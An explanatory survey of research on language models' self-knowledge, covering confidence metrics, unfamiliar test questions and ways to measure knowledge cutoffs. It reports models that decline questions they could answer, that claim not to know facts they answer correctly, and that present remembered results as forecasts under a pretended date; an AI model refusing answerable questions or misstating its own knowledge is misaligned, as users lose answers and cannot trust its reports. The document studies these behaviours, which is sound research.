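# Testing whether language models know what they do not know, with recent news and model-written questions

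## What the test measures and what counts as unfamiliar

A large language model answers factual questions from what its parameters retained of its training data, and it usually produces an answer even when that data did not contain the fact. Users therefore need another signal of when to trust an answer. The usual one is the model's *confidence*, which is the probability it gives, in words, numbers or behaviour, that its answer is correct. Behaviour includes *abstention*, or declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses the term *self-knowledge* for a model's ability to estimate whether its own answer is likely to be correct. In this sense, a model knows what it does not know if its confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right. This definition relates two measurable quantities, confidence and correctness, and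 applies whether or not the model has anything like awareness.

Testing whether a language model knows what it does not know requires questions it cannot answer. News published after the model's training data ends has become a common source. Another is a second large model, which can write questions in bulk, including questions about people, places and institutions that do not exist.

### When a model counts as knowing something

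Researchers cannot yet check a model's parameters for a given fact, so they judge what it knows from its answers, and their rules differ. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers to each question and in their main setting counted the question as known if at least one was correct. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, sampled eight and counted the question as known if at least six were correct, "weak" if two to five were, and "unknown" if fewer were. A question the model answers correctly only once is therefore known under the first rule but unknown under the second.

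A model that repeatedly fails a question may also still know the answer. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the word. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. Yet it picked the right word from four options, and it produced the word in 20 of 20 attempts when told that it began with "u". Across six models, success on previously failed English words was about 50 percentage points higher with the correct first letter than with a plain retry. The controls could not fully separate remembering the word from working it out from the hint. Either way, whether a model can answer depends on how it is asked, so a test should establish what is unknown with the same prompt it uses to collect confidence.

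### Why a familiar test set cannot show it

TriviaQA, a 2017 collection of trivia questions used throughout this literature, has been on the public web for years, so a recent model has probably seen many of its questions and answers in training. This problem is known as *contamination*. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 such questions correctly and states 90% confidence every time. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, even though it has not distinguished between any of the questions. Suppose it then answers 100 questions about events after its training, still stating 90% confidence each time, and guesses only five correctly. Its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 85 points. The model failed to vary its confidence in both tests, but the gap reveals this only in the second.

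One early remedy was to ask questions that have no answer. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 1,032 questions from sites such as Quora that three annotators agreed were unanswerable, such as whether humanity is alone in the universe. They mixed these with 2,337 questions answerable from Wikipedia. On a measure of how well a respondent picks out the unanswerable questions, GPT-4 scored 75.47% and human volunteers 84.93%. But a model can do well on this test by recognising that a question is philosophical, without knowing what its training left out. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) raises this objection to most honesty datasets, which leave out simple factual questions that a model cannot answer merely because it never encountered the fact. Recent news is a source of such questions.

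### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers often call such questions *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the data a system was trained on. The phrase is ambiguous, and researchers who use it may be testing quite different things.

"Unfamiliar" can mean that the *facts are absent* from the model's training data. This is hard to guarantee for a model that has read much of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and starts with a toy case, a model trained only on clean synthetic stories, so that any typo is new to it. For a full-sized model, testers can use events that happened after its training data ended. The model cannot have read reports of them, though it may guess the outcomes or infer them from earlier coverage.

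"Unfamiliar" can also mean that the questions are new to the *confidence estimator*, the method or trained component that outputs a confidence score, even if the model knows the facts. *CALIBER* (2026), for instance, trains a model's confidence on mathematics problems and then tests it on graduate-level science and general trivia. The trivia may have been in the model's original training data, but the confidence training didn't cover that kind of question.

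And it can mean that the *style is unusual* while the fact is old. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements and added typos, scrambled the word order or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words in front of it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

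where $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the tokens, or word pieces, of the statement. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. On the original wording of the simplest dataset the separation was nearly perfect for Llama 3.1 8B, and it worsened as perplexity rose. Because the researchers retrained the probes on each altered style, the decline cannot come from a probe meeting a style it had not trained on. They attribute it to the model's own representation of the fact.

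Recent-news questions address absent facts. They do little to test unusual style, since recent news reads much like older news. If the estimator learned from, say, trivia, these questions are also new to it, so a failure can have two causes at once. Model-written questions vary more. A question about an invented institute concerns an absent fact in the strictest sense, because the fact does not exist. If the *generator* (the model writing the test) bases a question on a well-known encyclopedia article, the tested model probably has the fact, and the question can at most be new to the estimator. Style depends on the generator's instructions, and without any on style it will tend to write fluent, conventional prose, the opposite of what Haller and colleagues set out to produce.

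Yang and colleagues used both recent material and model-written questions in 2023. They trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions to answer those it could and decline the rest. They then tested it on 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023 and on 1,000 questions that the model had generated itself and so could very likely answer. Of the questions about new papers that it could not answer, the version trained to state a numerical confidence declined 87.3%, compared with 28.9% for a model that was only told in the prompt that it could decline. It wrongly declined 5.1% of the self-generated questions. This error rate matters as much as the 87.3%, because a model that declined every question would have scored 100% on the new papers. But questions about scientific papers differ from trivia in subject as well as date, so the result doesn't separate the effect of missing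 facts from the effect of a different type of question.

### What a good response looks like

The right response depends on why the model lacks the answer.

| Kind of question | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Past event after the cutoff | Who won last week's by-election? | Abstain |
| Unresolved future event | Will the central bank raise rates at its next meeting? | Give a probability |
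| Invented entity | When did the (fictitious) Halvorsen Tidal Institute open? | Say that it appears not to exist |
| Known fact | Who was the first president of the United States? | Answer |

A question's row depends on the model and the date. A by-election is unresolved until polling day and a past event afterwards, and its result may be a known fact for any model trained on the coverage. When the format requires an answer to a question about a past event, a model can report very low confidence instead of abstaining.

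The row for future events departs from common practice because a forecast can be useful, and a tester can score it once the result is known. For example, a forecaster might give one candidate a 60% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election. Several honesty datasets treat the question of who will win as unanswerable and count "I don't know" as the correct reply.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) covers two of these rows at scale, with 750 questions on fabricated entities and 750 on events after the cutoff. It has no forecasting questions. Across 14 models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.95, which suggests that the same tendency to hold back affects both, at least among these models. The test also included 750 true but very obscure facts, chosen because the models probably could not recall them. The models still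 gave correct, unhedged answers 23.6% of the time. This illustrates why the table has no row for obscurity: the right response to a question about an obscure fact depends on whether the particular model knows it.

### Four measures of confidence

Interpreting the scores requires distinguishing calibration from discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. In the formulas below, a model answers $N$ questions, $p_i$ is its confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

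The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect, but the measure doesn't capture discrimination, which is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that always states its own average accuracy therefore scores zero, even though its confidence never varies. The score also depends on the choice of bins. Şenol and colleagues use ten confidence bins of equal width, while other researchers put equal numbers of answers in each bin.

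The *Brier score* is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so it cannot show how good a model is at each. It also depends heavily on how hard the test is. A model that gets 5% of answers right and always states 5% scores 0.0475, which looks excellent even though its stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

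The *Brier skill score* corrects for difficulty by comparing the model with a reference that states the overall accuracy $\bar{c}$ for every question:

$$\text{BSS} = 1-\frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{ref}}},\qquad \text{BS}_{\text{ref}}=\bar{c}\,(1-\bar{c})$$

A score of one is perfect, zero is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse. The score does not account for the reference's unfair advantage of using an accuracy that nobody could know until the test was over.

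*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The score does not measure the absolute level of confidence, so a model whose confidence never drops below 90% can still score 1.

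A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, and only the first two are correct. Its AUROC is 1 because both correct answers have higher confidence than both wrong ones. But its ECE is 0.40, its Brier score is 0.2525 and its skill score is −0.01. A model that got the same answers right but assigned 50% confidence to all four would do better on those three measures, though its AUROC would be only 0.5.

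Most of these metrics don't work on tests made up entirely of unanswerable questions. If every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin and the ECE equals the model's mean confidence, as Şenol and colleagues point out for their fabricated entities. AUROC has no correct answers to rank, and the skill score divides by zero. Such a test can only measure how low the model's confidence is, so a model that always said 0% would get a perfect score. To show whether a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, a test must also include known facts.

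In practice, too, a model that abstains more often isn't always better calibrated. In the same study, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained on 86% of questions, more than any other model, but its calibration on the questions it answered was middling. GPT-5.4-mini abstained on only 28% and had the second-best calibration of the 14 models.

### The 2022 starting point

The modern form of the question goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic. In it, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone and before answering.

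The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set, so that the model learned to aim for a score of about two thirds. They added an output to the model for this score and fine-tuned the whole network to predict it. They then tested the largest version, with 52 billion parameters, on tasks it had not seen during this training: arithmetic, writing Python functions, grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. For comparison, they trained a second version on TriviaQA and all of these tasks except GSM8K.

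| Test set | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

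The score worked well on trivia. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained version ranked questions only a little better than chance, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. The cause was uniformly low confidence on a task the model could often do. Including LAMBADA in the training fixed most of the problem, which suggests that the model could learn to predict its success on LAMBADA but had not learned this from trivia alone. On arithmetic, training on trivia alone produced excellent ranking but a mediocre Brier score, so discrimination carried over better than calibration did.

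The study used new tasks, but it did not test news from after the model's cutoff or questions written by another model. It tested whether a confidence estimator works on questions unlike those it was trained on, not what happens when the model lacks the facts. A poor result on LAMBADA also doesn't imply a poor result on unfamiliar factual questions, which are much more similar to trivia. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other knowledge datasets.

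### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model can get a high AUROC on trivia without any information about itself, because some questions are hard for everybody. If it has learned to recognise obscure subjects, it will give low scores to the questions it gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this problem. In one of their more striking examples, the model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. The article makes the question easier for any reader, so the example does not settle whether the model was judging its own knowledge or the question's general difficulty.

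Their direct test used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with identical architecture but different training data. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy plus a larger quantity of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to predict its own P(IK) on TriviaQA, then compared the predictions on the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions that only it got right. Model A averaged 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's, while model B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. If P(IK) tracked only general difficulty, both models should have favoured the same group of questions.

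So there was something specific to each model, but the gaps were small, at 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points. Even on the questions that only it could answer, each model on average rated itself more likely to fail than to succeed. In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model to predict both its own record and the other's. Starting from B gave better predictions of B's record (an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.846 when starting from A), but the choice of starting model made no difference for A's record.

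Later studies with larger models have mostly strengthened the deflationary reading. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model trained to make the same predictions about Llama.

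*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about that result. Any two of the study's three models agreed on about 80% of factual questions, either both succeeding or both failing, so one model's record predicts another's well and can hide any private information a model has about what it knows. On full test sets, the study also found no consistent advantage for probes that read the model's own activations. When it kept only the questions on which two models differed, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, those probes had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in every comparison, but none in mathematics. The factual advantage is close in size to the 2022 result. These models seem to have some self-knowledge about facts, but it is small compared with the information they share about which questions are hard.

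Unfamiliar questions make the two harder to separate, because models tend to be ignorant of the same things. Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models on 791,060 little-known facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking in Arabic and in English, and every model failed on at least two thirds of them in each language. They measured the overlap in what two models don't know by dividing the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one, and did the same for known facts. Between model families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. Some of that gap arises because the unknown sets are so large, but a list of what one model doesn't know still predicts quite accurately what another won't know. News from after every model's cutoff is the extreme case, because none of them can know it. Two models whose training ended at different times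 would make a sharper comparison, since only the later one could know about events in the months between. That comparison requires measured cutoffs, the dates after which accuracy on dated facts drops, rather than the cutoffs developers state.

A model tested on recent news may also react to the date in the question, which is a cruder shortcut than sensing the question's difficulty. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that a test made of easy old questions and new ones cannot distinguish a model that detects its own ignorance from one that reacts to the year 2025 in the text. Kazei therefore added 153 obscure questions from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The small model Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of the test's 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after the cutoff. It got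 about two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong and refused none of them.

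## Finding where a model's knowledge ends

A question about recent news can expose a model's ignorance only if the news broke after the model's knowledge ended. Testers therefore need to work out when that was before they choose questions, and they can start from three dates. The *stated cutoff* is when the developer says the training data ends. The *self-reported cutoff* is the date the model gives when asked. The *measured cutoff*, found by experiment, is the date after which the model's accuracy on dated facts drops. These dates can be years apart for the same model.

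In outline, the procedure is:

1. Record the stated cutoff and release date of the exact version under test.
2. Give that version several years of dated questions with web search switched off, once with permission to decline and once requiring an answer.
3. Put the scores in date order and find the last sharp drop.
4. Find the last month in which the model still did better than guessing.
5. Leave a safety margin, and take news questions only from later dates.

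### Three dates that disagree

Most of the evidence comes from two studies. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used questions about news to find the date when each of 35 models' knowledge ends. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the same for a smaller group of models with FinDendro, their benchmark of economic facts. Two dates in a cell of the table below mean that the model's accuracy dropped twice.

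| Model | Stated | Self-reported | Measured on news | Measured on economic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Early 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | Mid-2021 |
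| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Not tested | Third quarter of 2024 |

Users can learn from a stated cutoff roughly when the developer stopped collecting data, but not how much text from the final months went into training or how much of it the model retained. Accuracy often drops before the stated cutoff. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, audited 15 models from seven vendors and found measured cutoffs up to eight months before the stated ones. Studies that rely on stated dates can therefore mislabel facts. For example, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama-3.1-8B, but Pęzik and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on news dropped in March 2023.

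Published knowledge cutoff dates can conflict. Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, while *Re-Search* (2026) lists June 2024. Some developers publish no cutoff date.

A stated cutoff that is too early harms a test of ignorance more than one that is too late, because the tester then counts a correct answer as a lucky guess when the model knew it. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Pęzik and colleagues found a second drop in its accuracy on material from April 2022, so it evidently knew something about the months between. *Re-Search* gives a newer case. DeepSeek's public summary dates some of the training data for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to no later than about May 2025, and Jia's audit puts the end of the model's knowledge in July.

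Asking the model where its knowledge ends is the least reliable method, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. The researchers used ten prompts to ask the small open model OLMo2-1B for the current year. After *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, its answers averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, every prompt that produced a year produced 2023. When the researchers moved all the years in the fine-tuning examples forward by 200, the model answered 2223, which shows that its answer came from the examples rather than from any awareness of where its knowledge stopped.

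Self-reported cutoffs probably have a similar origin. GPT-OSS-120B gives September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-OSS may have learned the date from text by or about its predecessor.

### Dating the drop with news questions

Pęzik and colleagues started with about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. They grouped the items by topic within each day and selected stories that an average of ten outlets had covered. Wide coverage matters because a model can miss an obscure story even if its training data includes plenty of text from that week. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then extracted 8,415 candidate questions from the articles. The researchers checked them all by hand and kept 1,713.

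The researchers accepted only questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the press reported the event. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, since the holiday always falls on 5 May. They also rejected one about the winner of the 2021 Grand National, because it came from an article published a year after the race. They accepted a question about who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

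Each model answered all 1,713 questions, about seven for every week of news. The researchers instructed it not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then graded each response 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the *answer key*, the stored correct answer. On 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 with one annotator and 0.83 with the other.

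To locate the drop, they used PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), an algorithm that finds *changepoints*, the dates at which the average of a series shifts. In its usual form for averages, it works as follows. Put the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in date order, cut the series in $m$ places, and calculate the mean $\bar{s}_k$ of each of the $m+1$ segments. The cost of those cuts is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m+1}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{segment }k}\left(s_t-\bar{s}_k\right)^2+\beta m$$

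The first term adds up the squared distances between the scores and their segment's mean, so it is small when the scores within each segment are alike. Extra cuts can always reduce it, so the second term adds a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each cut. The algorithm returns the set of cuts that minimizes the sum of the two terms, so the tester doesn't need to choose the number of cuts in advance. "Pruning" means discarding positions that cannot belong to the best solution, which saves time without changing the result.

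Suppose a model's average scores over eight months are 1.6, 1.5, 1.7, 1.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the penalty for each cut is 1. With no cut, the mean is 0.9 and the squared distances from it sum to 3.96. A cut after the fourth month gives means of 1.6 and 0.2 and reduces the sum to 0.04, so the total with the penalty is 1.04. A second cut would reduce the sum by at most 0.04 and add another penalty of 1, so the algorithm stops at one cut.

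Some of the scores are noise. A model has a 50% chance of correctly guessing which of two named players won a tennis semi-final. The grader can also be too generous, for instance by giving credit for the reply that the boxer George Foreman is still alive when the question asks for the date of his death. To see how much this matters, Pęzik and colleagues looked at how a model that tends to guess scored on 252 questions from after its cutoff. The model got full marks on 7.9% of them and half marks on 10.7%, but the algorithm still found the boundary.

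The method fails when a model knows too little about every period. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 0.04 out of 2 across the whole test, so there was no drop in score to find.

### Three models, three kinds of drop

Grok 4 has the clearest boundary. Its average score stayed near 1.7 from the start of 2021 until November 2024, then dropped twice, about six weeks apart, while its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%. The first drop coincides with the stated cutoff.

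Claude Sonnet 4's scores have two changepoints, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score was 1.25 before the first, 0.93 between the two, and 0.05 after the second, while its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8% and then 95.1%. If a refusal scores zero, as the grading scale implies, dividing each average by the share of questions answered gives the average score on attempted questions, which is about 1.75 in both of the first two periods. So the model's answers were as good after February 2023 as before, and the drop in its average that month came entirely from additional refusals.

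Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic added more selective material later. But 18 of the 35 models they tested, including some from Amazon, Google, Meta and Mistral, also have a changepoint in January or February 2023. A shared cause seems more likely than so many training schedules happening to match. The developers may have used the same web data, or the questions may get harder at that point.

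Newer models' scores can help check the second explanation. On the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard of Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, whose knowledge extends into 2025, fell from 1.71 for February 2023 to 1.11 for March. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.86 in both months. The March questions may therefore be harder for some models, but a very knowledgeable model can still answer them.

GPT-OSS-120B has a single changepoint in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19, but its refusal rate only rose from 5.9% to 32.2%. After the drop, it still answered about two thirds of the questions, mostly incorrectly. Across all models, refusal rates after the last changepoint ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

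These refusals complicate the measurement because a developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its training data includes some of them. The model's score then falls at that date even if it could have answered correctly. Counting refusals doesn't show whether the model would have been right, so testers need a format that requires it to answer.

### Making the model commit to an answer

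FinDendro uses such a format. Qian and colleagues collected 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve interest-rate outcomes. They used the first published version of each figure, since agencies often revise figures later. For each numerical fact, they offered four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For example, the options for US inflation in June 2023 were 2.8%, 3.0% (the right answer), 3.2% and 3.4%.

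The model first picked only a value. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once, as a best guess, with "I do not know this value". The model therefore had to choose a value even when it picked an "I do not know" option.

A model can get many such questions right without remembering anything, because economic figures change slowly. For 47% of the numerical facts, repeating last month's figure was enough to pick the right option. The researchers removed these from the accuracy calculation, which left 1,007 facts. For interest rates, "unchanged" was correct in 78% of months, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and no change, then averaged the three. Always answering "unchanged" therefore scores only one third. After these controls, the two groups contain 1,340 facts in total, on which guessing scores about 27%.

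To date the end of a model's knowledge, they set a threshold halfway between chance, $C$, and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, $B_K$:

$$T_K = C+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(B_K-C\right)$$

A model that scored 67% on the earlier facts would have a threshold of 47%. Its knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above that threshold. The researchers dated the end of its claims similarly, as the last quarter in which it claimed to know at least half as many facts as it had for 2015 to 2020.

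GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only about 45% of them, an estimate based on the researchers' breakdown by period. The researchers report 38%, but that figure covers all 2,226 facts. When GPT-5 said it did not know a controlled fact from before its measured cutoff, it still answered correctly 75% of the time. In one case it said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then guessed 55.51, which was exactly right.

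Some of GPT-5's denials may still have been true. A rough memory of the share price at the time could be enough to rule out some of the four options, and "I do not know this value" might fairly describe that state. But a tester who took such a denial as proof that the model had never encountered the fact would usually be wrong.

The models' claims about what they knew did give some indication of their accuracy. GPT-5 was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it didn't. Part of that difference arises because models claim to know less about recent dates, so the researchers also compared facts from the same period. The gap then shrank to 18 percentage points for GPT-5, and it ranged from 8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 39 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 said it did not know any of the 231 controlled facts from after its measured cutoff.

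Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error and claimed to know facts it did not. Its stated cutoff was December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021. It still claimed knowledge at a high rate for facts dated up to early 2023, so for almost two years of facts, its claims were little evidence that it could answer correctly. A tester who trusted the stated cutoff would have assumed the model had learned these facts and mistaken its lack of knowledge for a failure to recall them.

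### Setting the clock back does not work

Testers could turn old news into unfamiliar news by telling a model that it is still 2019, if the model could ignore what it had learned since. Qian and colleagues tried a version of this by asking models to predict each figure, first with no date and then with an instruction to answer as they would have on the last day of the previous month. Given the instruction, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B presented remembered results as forecasts. The share of facts that GPT-5 claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Llama's share fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%.

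Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested a more explicit instruction to behave as if the model had an earlier knowledge cutoff. They kept only questions about events that every model could answer without the instruction. Three models gave answers consistent with the pretended cutoff on 65% to 81% of these questions. Success fell to between 39% and 62% on questions that depended only indirectly on a later event. Asking the model to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it improved the results, but none of the prompts came close to removing the later knowledge, so testers need news that the model has not encountered.

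### Why the boundary is blurred

A model's coverage of recent events thins out unevenly, so a single cutoff date doesn't show exactly what it knows. Because people keep writing about an event for years, the text a developer collects from the web contains less about last month than about the same month a year earlier.

The *LLMLagBench* leaderboard shows that knowledge ends sharply in some models and gradually in others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.57 for November 2024, 0.63 for December, 0.14 for January 2025 and zero for February. Claude Opus 4.5 declined much more slowly, from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09, 0.62, 0.21, 0.46 and 0.14 over the next five months, and reached zero in June. Its last changepoint is in January 2025, but it could still answer some questions about April. Coverage can also dip well before a model's knowledge ends. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.54 on news from April 2024 but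 1.21 on news from November 2024.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that different parts of a model's knowledge can have different dates. They defined the *effective cutoff* for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023, measured each model's perplexity on every version, and took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff.

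For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, the method gave a cutoff of March 2020. For the RedPajama model it gave mid-2019, although the training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers searched the data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. This happened because new crawls of the web pick up many old pages, and the software used to delete duplicates missed near-identical copies of the same article.

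A model may know some news from after its effective cutoff, so an early cutoff does not make later news safe to use. RedPajama matches 2019 best overall, but it trained on articles from 2023 and may well remember some facts from them. An effective cutoff shows where most of a model's knowledge lies in time, but a tester looking for unfamiliar news needs the date after which the model knows nothing. Changepoints have the same problem, because they mark a shift in the average and the model may still know some later facts.

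The boundary also depends on the kind of fact. Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of news lasted until September 2023, two years longer than its knowledge of economic figures. Widely reported events probably appear in far more training documents than one month's exchange rate, and the four answer options in FinDendro are so similar that a vague memory may not help. Jia therefore argues that testers should measure the cutoff on the same task as the test. For a test built from news, that means news questions in the same format.

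The results also depend on the threshold. When Qian and colleagues lowered it from half to one third of the way between chance and earlier accuracy, the boundaries for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one calendar quarter. But for GPT-4o, the gap between the end of its knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six.

### A check from verb tense

Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated the cutoff without asking about any facts. They gave a model prompts such as "In 1960 there", with different years, and measured the probabilities it assigned to the next word. For a year described as past in the training data, "was" and "were" are more likely than "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which this reverses is the model's implicit current year.

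They tested 13 *base models*, which are pre-trained but not fine-tuned on conversations. The implicit year differed from the end of the training data by 10 months on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months, and produced one outlier, an estimate of January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, whose data ends in December 2023.

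The implicit year is also hard to change. When the researchers put a different year in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), a version of OLMo2-1B trained with such prompts gave that year as the current one in 94.6% of 351 trials, but its verb tenses implied that year in only 1.7%. This fits FinDendro's results, where a date in the prompt changed the models' claims but not their accuracy.

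Asking for the "most recent" winner of a prize or host of the Olympics, and using the answer to date where a model's knowledge ends, gave poor results. The base models named the current holder in only 4% of cases and a previous holder in 81%, presumably because older winners appear more often in the training data. Questions should therefore be about one particular event rather than the latest in a series.

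Estimates of a model's cutoff based on verb tense are off by 10 months on average, which makes them too inaccurate for choosing the starting date of a news test. The method also requires the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It is most useful as a quick check on an open model with no stated cutoff.

### Choosing a safety margin

Qian and colleagues recommend leaving a margin after the measured cutoff but do not say how long it should be. A workable rule is to add three full months to the stated cutoff or to the last month in which the model scored clearly above guessing, whichever is later. The model's scores on news published after its release can serve as the guessing level, provided the developer hasn't updated the model since.

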